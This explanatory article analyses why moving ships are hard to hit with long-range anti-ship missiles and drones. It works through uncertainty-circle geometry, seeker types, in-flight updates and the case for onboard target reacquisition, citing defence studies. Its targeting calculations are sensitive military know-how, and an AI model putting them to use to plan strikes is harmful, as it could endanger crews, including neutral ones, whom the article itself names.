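# Moving ships, long weapon flights and the case for onboard target reacquisition

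## Why is a moving ship hard to hit from far away?

Anti-ship missiles are guided weapons fired at vessels from warships, submarines, aircraft and trucks on shore. The longest-ranged types travel far beyond what the crews firing them can observe. Mosier's *A System of Systems Analysis is Needed for Maritime Strike* gives the anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, a range of 1,000 nautical miles, or about 1,850 kilometres. Flying that far takes hours, and the ship keeps moving. Either someone sends the missile a newer position on the way, or the missile searches for the ship with its own sensors when it gets near. Engineers use the term reacquisition when a weapon itself detects, near the end of its flight, a target that others located before launch. Advocates of more autonomous weapons often start from this problem, because a weapon that searches alone on a busy sea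 also has to tell one ship from another.

### Why somebody else has to find the ship

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, while the sea's surface curves away beneath them. A radar ten metres above the water has a horizon about 13 kilometres away. It can detect a ship beyond the horizon only if part of the ship rises above it, so a ship ten metres tall disappears from view at about 26 kilometres. The Nautical Almanac's *Radar Navigation* adds that the atmosphere bends the rays a little, which extends the distance slightly. A taller mast increases the range and an aircraft increases it much more, but the firing ship's own radar cannot cover the hundreds of kilometres that its missiles can fly.

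The target's position therefore has to come from a third party, such as a patrol aircraft, a drone, a satellite or another ship. Mosier, a retired naval flight officer and Pentagon intelligence official, says this is true of all five long-range American missiles he compares. A navy that has the missiles may still lack a third party to locate the target. According to CIMSEC's *Expand the Navy's Over-the Horizon Targeting Solutions*, the US Navy has had few long-range sensors and has been unable to track a ship continuously after first detecting it.

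### From first detection to impact

The kill chain is the military term for the sequence of steps from detecting a target to hitting it and checking the result. Mosier, in *From Eyes Above*, counts thirteen consecutive steps in the maritime version, so a delay in any step delays the rest. The chain begins when a sensor picks up an unidentified contact, such as a radar echo, a radio emission or a shape in a satellite image. Analysts or software then have to distinguish warships from tankers, and enemy warships from everyone else's. The U.S. Naval Institute's *OTH Targeting* (1985) describes a British force in the Second World War that trained its guns on a ship it wrongly took for an escort of the *Bismarck*, and warns that misidentification remains a problem at ranges of several hundred miles.

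The next step is a report giving the ship's position and the time the sensor measured it. The report's age when it reaches the shooter or the weapon is called its "time late". Satellite data must go through ground processing and image analysis before anyone at sea can use it. There are also delays before the satellite collects the data, because someone has to request the pass, settle competing priorities and wait for the satellite to reach the right stretch of ocean.

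A commander then decides whether to attack. Rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may shoot, bar strikes on ships that take no part in the war. According to Mosier, whoever decides to launch is responsible for making sure the missile hits the target and not a neutral ship. This check also takes time. An article in Small Wars Journal proposes giving approval authority to the lowest practical level, which would save minutes by removing layers of review.

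*Guest Editor's Introduction* (Palumbo, 2010), an overview of homing missiles from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, divides a missile's flight into boost, mid-course and terminal phases. On a long anti-ship flight, the boost is brief enough to count as part of the mid-course phase, which then lasts from launch until the seeker starts to search. The seeker is the sensor and processor in the missile's nose that detect a target and steer the missile to it. Until the seeker takes over, the missile flies by inertial navigation, computing its position from its own measured accelerations, usually with corrections from GPS.

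During this stretch the missile may receive in-flight updates, messages that give a newer target position or a new order. The idea is not recent, since the U.S. Naval Institute's *Antiship Missiles Create New Challenges* mentions a version of the Otomat missile with a mid-course data link for targeting. The new anti-ship Tomahawk has both remedies, a seeker and a radio link that updates the missile in flight, according to Defense Systems' *Navy pushes deployment of seeker-enabled Tomahawk* (2016).

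In the terminal phase, the weapon steers by its own seeker. Palumbo, who writes mainly about missiles that intercept aircraft and other missiles, says this phase starts tens of seconds before impact at the earliest. An anti-ship missile can rely on its own sensors for much longer. *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, a report from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes the US Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) as a stealthy cruise missile that flies to an initial point by GPS, then uses its own sensors to locate, identify and home on the target. In its first free flight, the prototype made that switch about halfway to the target, according to DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013).

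The National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000), a study for the US Navy, gives two conditions for success at this moment. The target must lie inside the area that the seeker can cover, and the search must reach the target before the seeker mistakes another real object, called a false contact, for it. A missile that meets only the first condition can sink the wrong ship.

After impact, someone has to find out what the missile hit and how much damage it did. The firing ship is still over the horizon, so this last step in the chain depends on distant sensors, as the first one did.

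### Fixed targets and moving ones

This is less of a problem for fixed targets on land. A bridge or a command bunker doesn't move, so coordinates measured last month are still good today. Palumbo likewise says that inertial guidance suits a known point on the Earth, but not a target that moves unpredictably or whose location is uncertain at launch.

The land-attack and anti-ship Tomahawks make a fair comparison because the missiles were much the same but their targets differed. The land-attack version became a favourite weapon of American presidents. The first anti-ship version entered service in 1982 and did not last long, despite its radar seeker. A U.S. Naval Institute history of the missile gives two reasons: the fleet could not reliably identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and a fast ship could move a long way while the subsonic missile was flying.

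A ship's reported position starts to go out of date as soon as the sensor has measured it. The ship may now be anywhere in an area of uncertainty around that position, which grows with the ship's possible speed and the time since the last measurement. Knowing the ship's course narrows this area only until the ship turns. Mosier states that, for a hit, the missile must arrive and begin its search before the ship has had time to leave the area.

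### The weapons and their seekers

Speed and price differ enormously among the weapons that navies and irregular forces now use against ships.

- **Subsonic cruise missiles** are small jet-powered aircraft without pilots, often flying low over the water. LRASM, the anti-ship Tomahawk and the Norwegian-designed Naval Strike Missile all fly at about 450 knots (830 kilometres an hour) in Mosier's table.
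- **Supersonic missiles** leave the ship less time to move. The Standard Missile 6, an air-defence missile that can also attack ships, reaches more than 2,300 knots, with a range of only 130 nautical miles.
- **Anti-ship ballistic missiles** climb high on a rocket and fall towards the target at several times the speed of sound, which gives the seeker little time to search. China's DF-21D is the best-known example. The US Army has been developing a maritime seeker for its own Precision Strike Missile.
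- **Propeller-driven drones** are cheap and can fly very far, but many cruise at less than 200 kilometres an hour, so a distant ship has far longer to move than it would against a missile.
- **Uncrewed boats** carry explosives at the waterline. They are not much faster than a warship, and a human operator often steers them through a video link.

A slow weapon needs more help in finding its target, whether from updates or from a good seeker.

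Seekers differ mainly in what they detect. An active radar seeker transmits its own pulses and times the echoes, so it can measure distance as well as direction, and it works at night and in cloud. The Harpoon, a long-serving American missile, uses one only after the mid-course phase of its flight, according to the US Naval Air Systems Command's web page *Harpoon*. An active seeker's transmissions can warn the ship's crew, who may then try to jam or decoy the seeker.

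A passive radio seeker transmits nothing and detects the ship's own radar and radio signals. It can find the ship's direction but, as Palumbo notes, cannot readily measure its distance, and it cannot detect a ship that has switched off its transmitters. An infrared imaging seeker forms a picture from heat. It also transmits nothing, and radio jamming does not affect it, though fog and thick cloud can.

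Some missiles combine these. LRASM has a passive radio sensor and an infrared one, and published accounts disagree about which one searches for the ship. TWZ's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile* says the infrared seeker searches for ships and classifies them against a stored library of targets. An earlier DOT&E report says the radio sensor guides the missile to the ship and the infrared seeker finds the aim point on it. Defense Media Network's account of a test flight fits the DOT&E report. In that test, the missile detected three target vessels by their radio emissions, identified the intended one, and only then locked on with the infrared seeker. If the sensors still work this way, a ship that keeps radio silence is a harder target than the TWZ description implies.

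### The argument for reacquisition on board

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put the case for such a missile in 2013: radar aircraft and GPS satellites "may not always be available" to help with a long-range attack. NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)* makes the same case for the weapon that came out of the programme, which it credits with less dependence on surveillance platforms, network links and GPS. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

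1. Ships move far during long flights.
2. In-flight updates correct for this movement.
3. An enemy can cut the updates.
4. Without updates, a weapon that cannot find the ship again will miss.
5. Therefore long-range anti-ship weapons need onboard reacquisition, and with it some power to choose among the ships they find.

A ship moves far during a long weapon flight. You can calculate how far using the ship's speed, the weapon's speed and the distance between them at launch, so people can reasonably dispute only which distances and delays are realistic.

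Updates sent to a missile in flight can correct for the ship's movement. In one LRASM test, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, a bomber sent the missile new target data in flight, and the missile then switched to autonomous guidance, found the target and hit it. But such updates require a sensor that is tracking the ship.

The claim that an enemy can cut the updates also needs evidence, which is hard to get before a war. Mosier expects surveillance aircraft to be early targets in a conflict with China or Russia, and he assumes that both countries can attack satellites and their ground stations. He also thinks that large constellations of small satellites partly offset the danger. An enemy who can interrupt a link for ten minutes may not be able to cut it for a whole flight, so anyone making the claim needs to specify which they mean. The US Navy seems to be hedging. According to DOT&E,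 the next LRASM version, C-3, is due to gain communications beyond line of sight, which suggests that the Navy doesn't expect such links to be useless in war.

Even with working data links, a weapon that cannot find a moving ship again will struggle to hit it. The National Research Council modelled attacks on a surface target moving at 40 knots. A weapon with no seeker and a kill radius of 200 feet (about 60 metres) needed a report of the target's position every five seconds, accurate to 70 feet and less than a second old. With a simple short-range seeker, it needed a report only every 30 seconds, accurate to 500 feet and up to two and a half seconds old, provided that false contacts were about 3,000 feet apart.

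This makes the first half of the conclusion nearly uncontroversial. Anti-ship missiles have carried seekers for decades, and Mosier lists one for all five missiles in his table. The second half, about the power to choose, does not follow from the first and needs its own argument. The council's simple seeker could not tell the target from a false contact. That hardly matters on an empty sea, where the only ship in the search area is the right one. With other ships nearby, the weapon either homes on whatever it finds first or needs a rule for accepting one ship and rejecting another. How much choosing the weapon must do therefore depends on the traffic and the size of the area of uncertainty. Good targeting before launch reduces both that area and the number of ships inside it. According to an article on the Precision Strike Missile that SD Québec reposted, the US Army needs more than a new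 seeker to hit a moving target beyond the horizon. NAVAIR writes of "less-precise target cueing data", which still comes from outside the weapon.

Whether a missile needs to reacquire its target on its own is partly a policy question. A commander who loses track of a ship can hold fire, move closer or wait for another satellite pass, and a government can spend its money on more robust data links instead of more capable seekers. Each of these options has military disadvantages. Whether those are worse than letting a missile sort through ships on its own is a judgement about acceptable risk, including the risk to neutral crews, and can't be settled by calculating ship speeds. The terminology is also unsettled. DARPA called LRASM "autonomous", while NAVAIR describes its guidance as "semi-autonomous", a term that in US policy depends on whether a human operator has selected the target.

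## How far can a ship get, and how much sea must the weapon then search?

A warship at 30 knots covers 55.6 kilometres in an hour, or a little under a kilometre a minute. Its area of uncertainty expands at that rate in every direction until someone measures its position again.

### The size of the circle

No sensor measures a position perfectly, so at the moment of detection the ship was somewhere within a distance e of the reported point. By launch, when the weapon receives its last report, that report has aged by a time L, its time late. The weapon then flies for a time F. A ship with a top speed of v can move v × L before launch and v × F during the flight, in any direction. It must therefore lie inside a circle of radius

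R = e + v × (L + F)

and area πR². A minute of delay before launch matters exactly as much as a minute of flight. Because the area depends on the square of the radius, doubling the time roughly quadruples the sea in which the ship may be.

The table below assumes the easiest case for the attacker, in which the ship's initial position is known perfectly and the weapon launches at the instant of measurement. The ship moves at 30 knots.

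| Weapon and distance | Speed | Flight time | Radius | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic missile, 110 km | 900 km/h | 7 min | 7 km | 145 km² |
| Subsonic missile, 500 km | 900 km/h | 33 min | 31 km | 3,000 km² |
| Subsonic missile, 1,600 km | 900 km/h | 1 h 47 min | 99 km | 31,000 km² |
| Ballistic missile, 1,500 km | 7,500 km/h on average | 12 min | 11 km | 390 km² |
| Propeller drone, 1,000 km | 180 km/h | 5 h 33 min | 310 km | 300,000 km² |

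The third circle is about the size of Belgium and the last about the size of Italy. The ratio of the ship's speed to the weapon's speed equals the ratio of the distances they travel, which gives a quick way to check the radii. A 900 km/h missile is 16 times as fast as the ship, so the ship moves a sixteenth of the distance that the missile flies. The ship moves nearly a third as far as the drone.

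The first subsonic row is close to a Harpoon shot, and the second is close to the limit of the first anti-ship Tomahawk, which had a range of 460 kilometres according to CSIS, the Washington think tank. The third combines a range that the U.S. Naval Institute gives for the land-attack Tomahawk with that missile's top cruising speed of 560 miles an hour. At the missile's slowest cruising speed, 375 miles an hour, the ship could get 147 kilometres away instead of 99. Such flights are a current concern because the new anti-ship Tomahawk restores a long-range capability that the US Navy had lacked since the 1990s, according to Army Recognition's *US Navy's USS Spruance destroyer fires new Maritime Strike Tomahawk missile* (2026).

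Hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, belong near the ballistic row. Sandboxx's *Long-distance targeting is much harder than people think* gives a flight time of about 15 minutes for 1,000 miles at Mach 5. In that time the ship moves 14 kilometres.

### What one pass covers

Whether a circle 31 kilometres in radius is large depends on how much sea the weapon can search. The naval blog Naval Gazing (2018) makes this point about every kind of weapon.

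If a seeker detects every ship within 10 kilometres on either side of the weapon's path, it searches a swath 20 kilometres wide. This illustrative figure is perhaps generous, as *An analytical high value target acquisition model* (Becker, 1986), a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, used a hypothetical swath of 6 nautical miles, or 11 kilometres. If the weapon also flies straight through the centre of the circle, and the ship is equally likely to be anywhere inside it, the chance that the ship lies in the swath is the fraction of the circle's area that the swath covers. *Notes on Firing Theory* (Washburn, 2002) uses the same kind of ratio for a target equally likely to be anywhere in a large area, where the chance of a kill is the weapon's "lethal area" divided by the whole area.

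For a swath that reaches a distance w to each side, with R larger than w, the share is

(2/π) × [arcsin(w/R) + (w/R) × √(1 − (w/R)²)]

with the arcsine in radians. If R is smaller than w, the pass covers everything. The last column of the next table adds one hour of time late to each case.

| Flight | Share covered, no delay | Share covered, report one hour old at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Subsonic missile, 110 km | 100% | 20% |
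| Subsonic missile, 500 km | 40% | 15% |
| Subsonic missile, 1,600 km | 13% | 8% |
| Ballistic missile, 1,500 km | 96% | 19% |
| Propeller drone, 1,000 km | 4% | 3% |

In the 500-kilometre case, the hour of delay widens the circle from 31 to 86 kilometres in radius, and the share of it covered in one pass falls from 40% to 15%. The share shrinks more slowly than the area grows because a pass across a bigger circle is also longer. With Becker's narrower swath, the 40% becomes 23%.

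The ballistic figure needs a caveat because a steeply falling missile examines a patch of sea, which covers less than a strip. With no delay, a patch with a radius of 10 kilometres covers 81% of the circle, but one with a radius of 5 kilometres covers only 20%. A ballistic missile's speed keeps the circle small, but the attacker still needs a seeker that can examine most of it in the last moments of the fall.

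A cruise missile can make more than one pass when searching for a ship. *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory*, by Hatch, Luber and Walker, describes Outlaw Shark, a set of US Navy exercises that tested whether ship positions gathered from many sources could target a missile hundreds of miles away. The exercises simulated launches of the first anti-ship Tomahawk in the Mediterranean, using a ground station in Naples, a surface ship and a submarine. The laboratory concluded that such targeting was feasible. One of its staff then wrote a manual that described the problem in terms of how accurate and recent the reports were, and set out search patterns for the missile to fly. The Tomahawk's control systems on ships and submarines later chose the pattern and calculated the probability of success. Because the launches were simulated, no seeker had to find a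 ship, so the exercises only weakly tested that last step.

Searching also uses fuel and time. A missile with a 20-kilometre search swath must fly at least another 150 kilometres to cover the 3,000 square kilometres of the 500-kilometre case. That takes ten minutes, in which the ship can move another nine kilometres. In the 1,600-kilometre case, the search would need more than 1,500 kilometres of flying, almost as much as the journey out, and a missile fired near the limit of its range doesn't have enough fuel for that.

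### Why an even circle is pessimistic

A ship reaches the rim of the circle only by sailing in a straight line at full speed, yet an even spread gives a square kilometre there the same weight as one at the centre. If the ship instead holds one course and one speed, with every course and every speed up to 30 knots equally likely, it tends to be nearer the centre. One pass then covers its position 58% of the time in the 500-kilometre case and 26% in the 1,600-kilometre case, up from 40% and 13% with an even spread.

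An alarmed crew can make the ship harder to find than if it were equally likely to be anywhere in the circle. If the ship runs at 30 knots on a heading the attacker doesn't know, it will be on the rim, and the shares drop to 21% and 6%.

Becker also modelled the ship's position with a bell-shaped probability distribution, which makes positions near the centre more likely. With a standard deviation of 1.5 nautical miles, the ship lay inside a single missile's search area 93% of the time. This fell to 62% at 3 nautical miles and 16% at 9, even though Becker lengthened the search area to suit the larger errors. The inputs were invented for illustration, so the percentages don't describe a real missile. The steep drop comes from the width of the search swath, which the attacker cannot extend in the same way as its length.

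The attacker gains far more by knowing where the ship is heading. A sensor that has tracked the ship can report its course and speed as well as its position, so the attacker can aim at the ship's predicted position. The size of the search then depends on the error in the measured velocity multiplied by the elapsed time, rather than on the ship's speed.

Cannon (2004), in *Sensor to Shooter Timeline Equation*, a US Army briefing about targets on land, puts this into a formula:

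total error = √[(location error)² + (velocity error × time)² + (delivery error)²]

Delivery error is the weapon's inaccuracy in reaching a chosen point. The formula combines the squares of the errors because independent errors are seldom all in the same direction. The result is therefore a typical error, whereas R is an outer limit.

In Cannon's worked example, an observer spots a vehicle on a road and calls for a missile from about 40 kilometres away. The location and delivery errors are 10 metres each, the velocity error is 1.2 metres a second, and 280 seconds pass between observation and impact. The total error is 336 metres, almost all of it from velocity error multiplied by time, compared with 14 metres for a parked vehicle.

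By the same reasoning, if the attacker knows the ship's velocity to within 3 knots in any direction, a tenth of the speed used so far, every radius in the first table shrinks to a tenth. The 1,600-kilometre flight then leaves a circle with a radius of just under 10 kilometres, which one pass covers completely. The drone's circle shrinks to a radius of 31 kilometres, the same as for the 500-kilometre missile when the attacker doesn't know the ship's course, and one pass covers 40% of it.

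All of this depends on the ship holding its course. Becker, whose thesis includes a similar calculation for ships in an appendix, considers steady motion a reasonable assumption if the enemy hasn't noticed the tracking and is unlikely to get early warning of the strike. For an alerted enemy, Becker recommends modelling the ship as moving randomly or fleeing from its last known position. A wrong prediction can also be further from the ship than the reported position is. If a ship reported as sailing north at 30 knots turns round at once, then after 33 minutes it is 31 kilometres from its reported position but 62 kilometres from the predicted one.

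### Is flight time really the problem?

Dmitry Filipoff, an editor at the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), thinks people overrate the movement of ships during a missile's flight. In *Fighting DMO, Pt. 6*, part of a series on how a dispersed fleet should fight, he writes that missiles travel 15 to 50 times faster than warships. A few minutes of skilled manoeuvre mattered in the age of naval gunfights, but he thinks a ship facing a missile salvo has to rely on its defences and on deception.

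CIMSEC's *Smart Missile Tactics and Behaviors*, an unfinished draft chapter by Filipoff, makes the argument most fully. Its first example is a salvo that flies 300 miles at 600 miles an hour. In that half-hour, a ship at 30 knots moves about 15 miles, and Filipoff estimates that one seeker's search area probably spans that distance. Turning after launch does little for the ship unless it can hide in a squall or behind something else that blocks the seeker. Filipoff writes that ships "are practically standing still" to a ballistic or hypersonic missile.

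In Filipoff's account, the area of uncertainty grows mostly before launch, because the ship keeps moving while officers decide whether to act on a contact report and then ready enough missiles. He makes an exception for especially long flights, such as the Tomahawk's. The draft is consistent with the published series, where Filipoff writes in CIMSEC's *Fighting DMO, Part 5* (2023) that the area stays relatively small for the fastest weapons but can grow to thousands of square miles for long-range subsonic ones.

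The coverage table supports much of this. An hour's delay cuts the short-range missile's coverage from 100% to 20% and the ballistic missile's from 96% to 19%, while the drone's is only 4% even without a delay. Time late matters more than flight time whenever the delay is longer than the flight. That threshold is just over seven minutes for the 110-kilometre shot, an hour and 47 minutes for the 1,600-kilometre shot, and more than five and a half hours for the drone.

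In Filipoff's own example in the CIMSEC draft, though, the seeker examines a triangle of sea 15 miles deep and 10 miles wide. The ship can go 15 nautical miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle about 35 ordinary miles across. A single missile flying through the middle searches about 36% of that circle. The argument that the ship barely moves therefore works only if the attacker knows its course or fires several missiles side by side. Filipoff usually has a salvo in mind, but the half-hour figure should offer little reassurance to a navy that expects to fire one or two missiles at a time.

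Flight sometimes takes longer than the steps before launch. In Cannon's example, it takes 240 of the 280 seconds, while command and the launcher take 20 each. Cannon still calls time the biggest driver of error and the one with the most room for improvement. The briefing also warns that human checks on rules of engagement and harm to civilians are harder to automate. If a navy cut its decision time to a few minutes, flight would again be the larger part of the delay, at least for subsonic missiles.

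There is a very strong case that flight time matters little at short range. Navy Matters, a blog often critical of US Navy spending, calculated how far a ship could move during the flight of a new version of the Harpoon missile that could accept guidance in flight. The missile covers 60 miles in 6.6 minutes, and a 30-knot ship moves 3.3 nautical miles in that time, presumably still within the seeker's reach. The blogger concluded that the new feature was hardly worth its cost. One reader objected that an aircraft might carry the missile for about an hour between the first sighting and the launch. The blogger replied that a fresh report could go to the aircraft instead of the missile. That is a fair answer as long as somebody still has the ship in view, because only the age of the newest report matters.

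In a paper defending aircraft carriers, the Lexington Institute (2025) argues that most Chinese missiles fired at them would miss or be destroyed, partly because the carriers would move miles during a missile's flight. A carrier at 30 knots could indeed move about seven miles during a ballistic missile's 12-minute flight. But seven miles is not much if the report of the carrier's position was fresh and the missile's seeker can search a wide area. The carrier benefits much more if the enemy takes an hour to act on a report.

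Filipoff's draft still supports giving missiles the ability to search, arguing that missiles able to search together would let a fleet fire sooner and on less information. If that is right, slow decisions are a stronger reason than long flights for giving missiles this ability. A navy could also speed up its reports and decisions, which would help every missile it owns, including those with simple seekers.

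### Searching side by side

Several missiles can search more sea than one, but only if they spread out. Becker calculated that, with the largest position error, the chance that the ship lay in the searched area rose from 16% for one missile to 18% for ten flying down the same line with the same search instructions. The chance rose only because the ten had a longer search area. Becker's thesis suggests that spreading the missiles out might do better.

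A warship can launch only a few missiles at a time, so they naturally fly in a column. Filipoff points out that the seekers in a column all search the same strip. Missiles flying abreast each search a different strip, and if data links connect them, one that finds the target can direct the others to it. To fly abreast, they have to form up after launch, which uses fuel and requires either outside instructions or some ability to organise themselves.

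The CIMSEC draft gives the area of uncertainty after three hours at 30 knots as roughly 42,000 square miles, with a note to check the calculation. The correct figure is about 33,700 square miles (87,000 square kilometres), since the radius is 90 nautical miles. Filipoff then has 30 missiles fly abreast for 300 miles and counts each as searching 1,500 square miles, or 45,000 in all. This is an underestimate, because a seeker with a view 10 miles wide sweeps 3,000 square miles over that distance.

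The circle's width and depth are a better test than total area, however, because the missiles also sweep the sea between the launcher and the circle, where the ship cannot be. Including the half-hour flight brings the circle's radius to 105 nautical miles, making it about 240 ordinary miles across. At 10-mile intervals, 25 missiles can span that width, so Filipoff's 30 are enough. But the far edge lies about 120 miles beyond the ship's reported position. A missile with a range of 300 miles can reach it only if the launcher is within about 180 miles of that position, and the missiles on the flanks must fly further than those in the centre. A salvo flying abreast can therefore make up for three hours of delay only if the ship was well within range.

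Searching with a line of missiles has serious drawbacks. Elsewhere in the series, Filipoff observes that an American destroyer firing 30 to 40 anti-ship Tomahawks at once may reveal that it has few left. A line of missiles with their radars on also gives the enemy early warning. When one missile finds the ship, the others have to turn towards it, some from more than a hundred miles away. The area in which the whole salvo can still regroup, called the "area of convergence" in the draft, shrinks as the missiles burn fuel. Filipoff therefore suggests that commanders may prefer a narrower search that leaves more missiles able to attack together. They may also concentrate on the parts of the circle where the ship is more likely to be.

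None of this helps a ballistic missile much. Filipoff writes that its steep dive limits how much sea its seeker can examine, and that once committed, the missile cannot easily reject a false contact and resume searching. It depends on arriving before the original report is out of date.

### Which weapons face the problem

If the weapon's sensor covers 10 kilometres to each side and the ship's reported position is exact and current at launch, a 30-knot ship needs just under 11 minutes to get beyond the reach of a single pass through that position. In that time a subsonic missile flies about 160 kilometres, and a 180 km/h drone only 32. After about 27 minutes, a pass covers half the circle the ship could have reached, and by then the missile has flown 400 kilometres and the drone 80. If the report is already ten minutes old at launch, the missile's coverage falls to half after about 250 kilometres.

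The premise therefore holds for subsonic missiles fired over several hundred kilometres, most strongly for the Tomahawk at full range, and for slow drones at almost any long range. It is false for a Harpoon-type shot unless the report of the ship's position is old. It is also mostly false for ballistic and hypersonic missiles. At 7,500 km/h, a missile whose seeker covers a patch 10 kilometres in radius can fly about 1,900 kilometres before the circle the ship could have reached is twice the area of that patch.

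These distances assume that the attacker doesn't know where the ship is heading. If the report is fresh and the ship doesn't turn, knowing its velocity to within 3 knots makes them all ten times longer. If the ship does turn, someone has to detect the turn and send the missile an update, and the ship's time to move is then counted from the new measurement. Otherwise the seeker has to search the larger circle, which may contain other ships.

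## How do updates in flight keep the weapon on the right ship?

An update in flight makes the length of the flight almost irrelevant. With regular updates, the ship has had time to move only since the newest measurement that reached the weapon. Suppose a measurement arrives every T minutes and is L minutes old on arrival. In the worst case, the weapon begins its search just before the next one is due, so the radius of the area of uncertainty is

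R = e + v × (T + L)

where e is the error in the measurement and v is the ship's top speed, as before. Flight time no longer appears.

If the weapon receives an update every ten minutes, and each is two minutes old when it arrives, a 30-knot ship can move about 11 kilometres from its last reported position before the next update. A seeker with a 20-kilometre swath can search 96% of the circle with that radius in one pass. Without updates, one pass covered 13% of the area where the ship could be for the subsonic missile fired from 1,600 kilometres away, and 4% for the propeller drone.

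### From the sensor to the missile

Each update starts with a measurement, often by a radar on an aircraft. Radar measures distance precisely but direction less well. At 200 kilometres, an error of a tenth of a degree puts the estimated position about 350 metres from the ship. Combining measurements from two radars in different directions can reduce this error, because each radar's precise distance compensates for the other's less precise bearing.

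Next, a computer or an operator has to match the measurement to a ship and add it to that ship's track, the record of its successive positions. A 30-knot ship moves less than 500 metres in 30 seconds, so with frequent reports there is rarely any doubt about the match. In half an hour it can move 28 kilometres, and every ship within that distance of the new position becomes a candidate. A wrong match can do more harm than a late report because the update then steers the missile towards the wrong ship.

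The US Navy had this problem in the 1970s, according to Hess and Holland's *Before and After Outlaw Shark*. In a 1972 trial called Outlaw Hawk, satellite intelligence reached an aircraft carrier so late that it was useful only for analysis after the exercise. The later Outlaw Shark terminals sorted reports into tracks automatically, and crews found the results valuable. But the reports typically took 20 minutes or more to arrive and came only once or twice an hour, too seldom to track the target or the ships around it unambiguously. Even with two reports an hour, the formula gives a radius of 46 kilometres. Because of these delays and gaps, Hess and Holland are less positive about the exercises than the Johns Hopkins laboratory, which concluded that such targeting was feasible.

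They add that a better satellite system, introduced in the 1980s, cut the delay to seconds and reported every surface ship often enough to track it reliably. But by the time the fleet had all the receiving equipment, the Navy had converted most of its Tomahawks to attack land targets, so it had little chance to use the system with anti-ship Tomahawks.

Once the measurement has joined a track, a computer predicts where the ship will be when the missile gets there. This is where a stream of reports beats a single one. One position gives no clue to the ship's course, but two give a rough course and speed. For two reports a time T apart, each with a typical error e, the typical error in the position predicted for a time τ after the second report is

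e × √[(1 + τ/T)² + (τ/T)²]

provided that the ship holds its course. If each report is accurate to 500 feet (about 150 metres) and they are ten minutes apart, the error after another half-hour is 2,500 feet, or 760 metres. From a single report, the attacker would know only that the ship was somewhere within 28 kilometres.

Two reports that are just as accurate but only 30 seconds apart help much less, because the measured speed is typically wrong by 14 knots, nearly half the ship's speed. Ten such reports in a row reduce the error to about one knot. Engineers therefore use a tracking filter, a program that combines successive reports and revises the estimated course and speed as each new one arrives. It has to give recent reports more weight because older ones no longer match the ship's course once it has turned.

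The new position still has to reach the missile. A direct radio link needs no satellite, but the Earth's curvature limits its range, as it does radar's. A ship with an antenna 30 metres up loses contact with a missile flying at 30 metres after about 45 kilometres. An aircraft at 10,000 metres can keep contact with the same missile to roughly 430 kilometres. Beyond that, the message has to pass through another aircraft or a satellite.

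An officer from the destroyer USS Stethem, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, describes the satellite link introduced with a later land-attack Tomahawk. A controller can request the missile's estimated time to the target and the results of its self-tests, then send it a new route or a new target. The "aimpoint update", the message best suited to urgent targets, changes only the target's coordinates. The missile then flies straight towards them without allowing for terrain, air defences or airspace restrictions. Terrain hardly matters over open water, but a straight path may take the missile past the target ship's escorts.

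An early change of course requires only a small turn and adds little distance. If the missile is 100 kilometres from its old aimpoint and the ship has moved 20 kilometres to one side, it turns by 11 degrees and flies two kilometres further. If the same correction arrives when the missile is 20 kilometres away, it must turn by 45 degrees and fly eight kilometres further, and its seeker may have been searching the wrong area. So updates can be infrequent for most of a long flight, as long as they are frequent near the end.

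### How good do the updates have to be?

A designer can vary the accuracy of each position, the interval between reports and their time late. In the National Research Council's study, the committee calculated which combinations of the three would let the weapon, or the aircraft carrying it, reacquire the intended target 90% of the time. The target moved at 40 knots among randomly scattered false contacts and tried to evade. The committee assumed that the target's crew might know how often and how accurately the sensors measured its position, and timed the target's turns to cause the largest tracking error.

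The study compared three kinds of attack. In the first, a crewed aircraft carries an inexpensive weapon to the area and finds the target with a complex sensor, which has a range of about 10 nautical miles. The second uses the missile already mentioned, whose simple seeker has a range of 1.5 nautical miles. The third uses the guided bomb or shell, which has no seeker and receives target positions by radio. The table compares all three, again with false contacts 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) apart, though this spacing doesn't affect the weapon without a seeker. The aircraft's sensor and crew reject 80% of the false contacts. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

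| What finds the target | Report every | Accurate to | Time late | Oldest position on arrival | Movement at 40 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft with complex sensor | 75 s | 500 ft | under 5 s | 80 s | 1,650 m |
| Missile with simple seeker | 30 s | 500 ft | under 2.5 s | 32.5 s | 670 m |
| Weapon with no seeker | 5 s | 70 ft | under 1 s | 6 s | 120 m |

The 120 metres in the last row is twice the kill radius of the weapon without a seeker, so that weapon depends on the tracking filter's prediction even when reports are this frequent.

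Adding the simple seeker makes the permitted interval between reports six times longer and the permitted position error seven times larger. Replacing it with the aircraft's much better sensor lengthens the interval by only another factor of two and a half, so most of the benefit comes from having any seeker at all. A seeker lets the weapon tolerate poor communications, although the simple one in this example still needs a report every half-minute.

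The equipment of 2000 could support that. JSTARS was a US Air Force radar aircraft that tracked moving vehicles. According to the National Research Council, one JSTARS could report about every 30 seconds over thousands of square miles and easily meet the 500-foot requirement. The military's main direct data network refreshed every 12 seconds, and the satellite link then planned for the Tomahawk could carry a report at least every nine seconds. Both links were fast enough for the first two kinds of attack. The committee said the requirements for a weapon without a seeker would be difficult to meet, though combining several sensors might make them achievable for a weapon with a large kill radius. Leaving out the seeker makes each weapon cheaper, but the savings have to go into a better targeting system.

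In *Missile Development Trade Studies to Accomplish Long Range Engagements*, St. John and Hester of Lockheed Martin simulated missile launches at ranges of up to 18 kilometres, with a spotter passing on the target's position up to 30 seconds late. They ran each case 100 times. In one set of runs, every extra kilometre flown before the seeker found the target gave errors in the target's measured speed about five more seconds to grow. The same sideways error also puts the target further off the missile's nose as the missile gets closer. A target one kilometre to the side of its expected position is about 6 degrees off the nose at a range of 10 kilometres, but 27 degrees off at 2 kilometres. St. John and Hester concluded that a missile with no updates can hit moving targets at very long range only if its own sensor has a long range.

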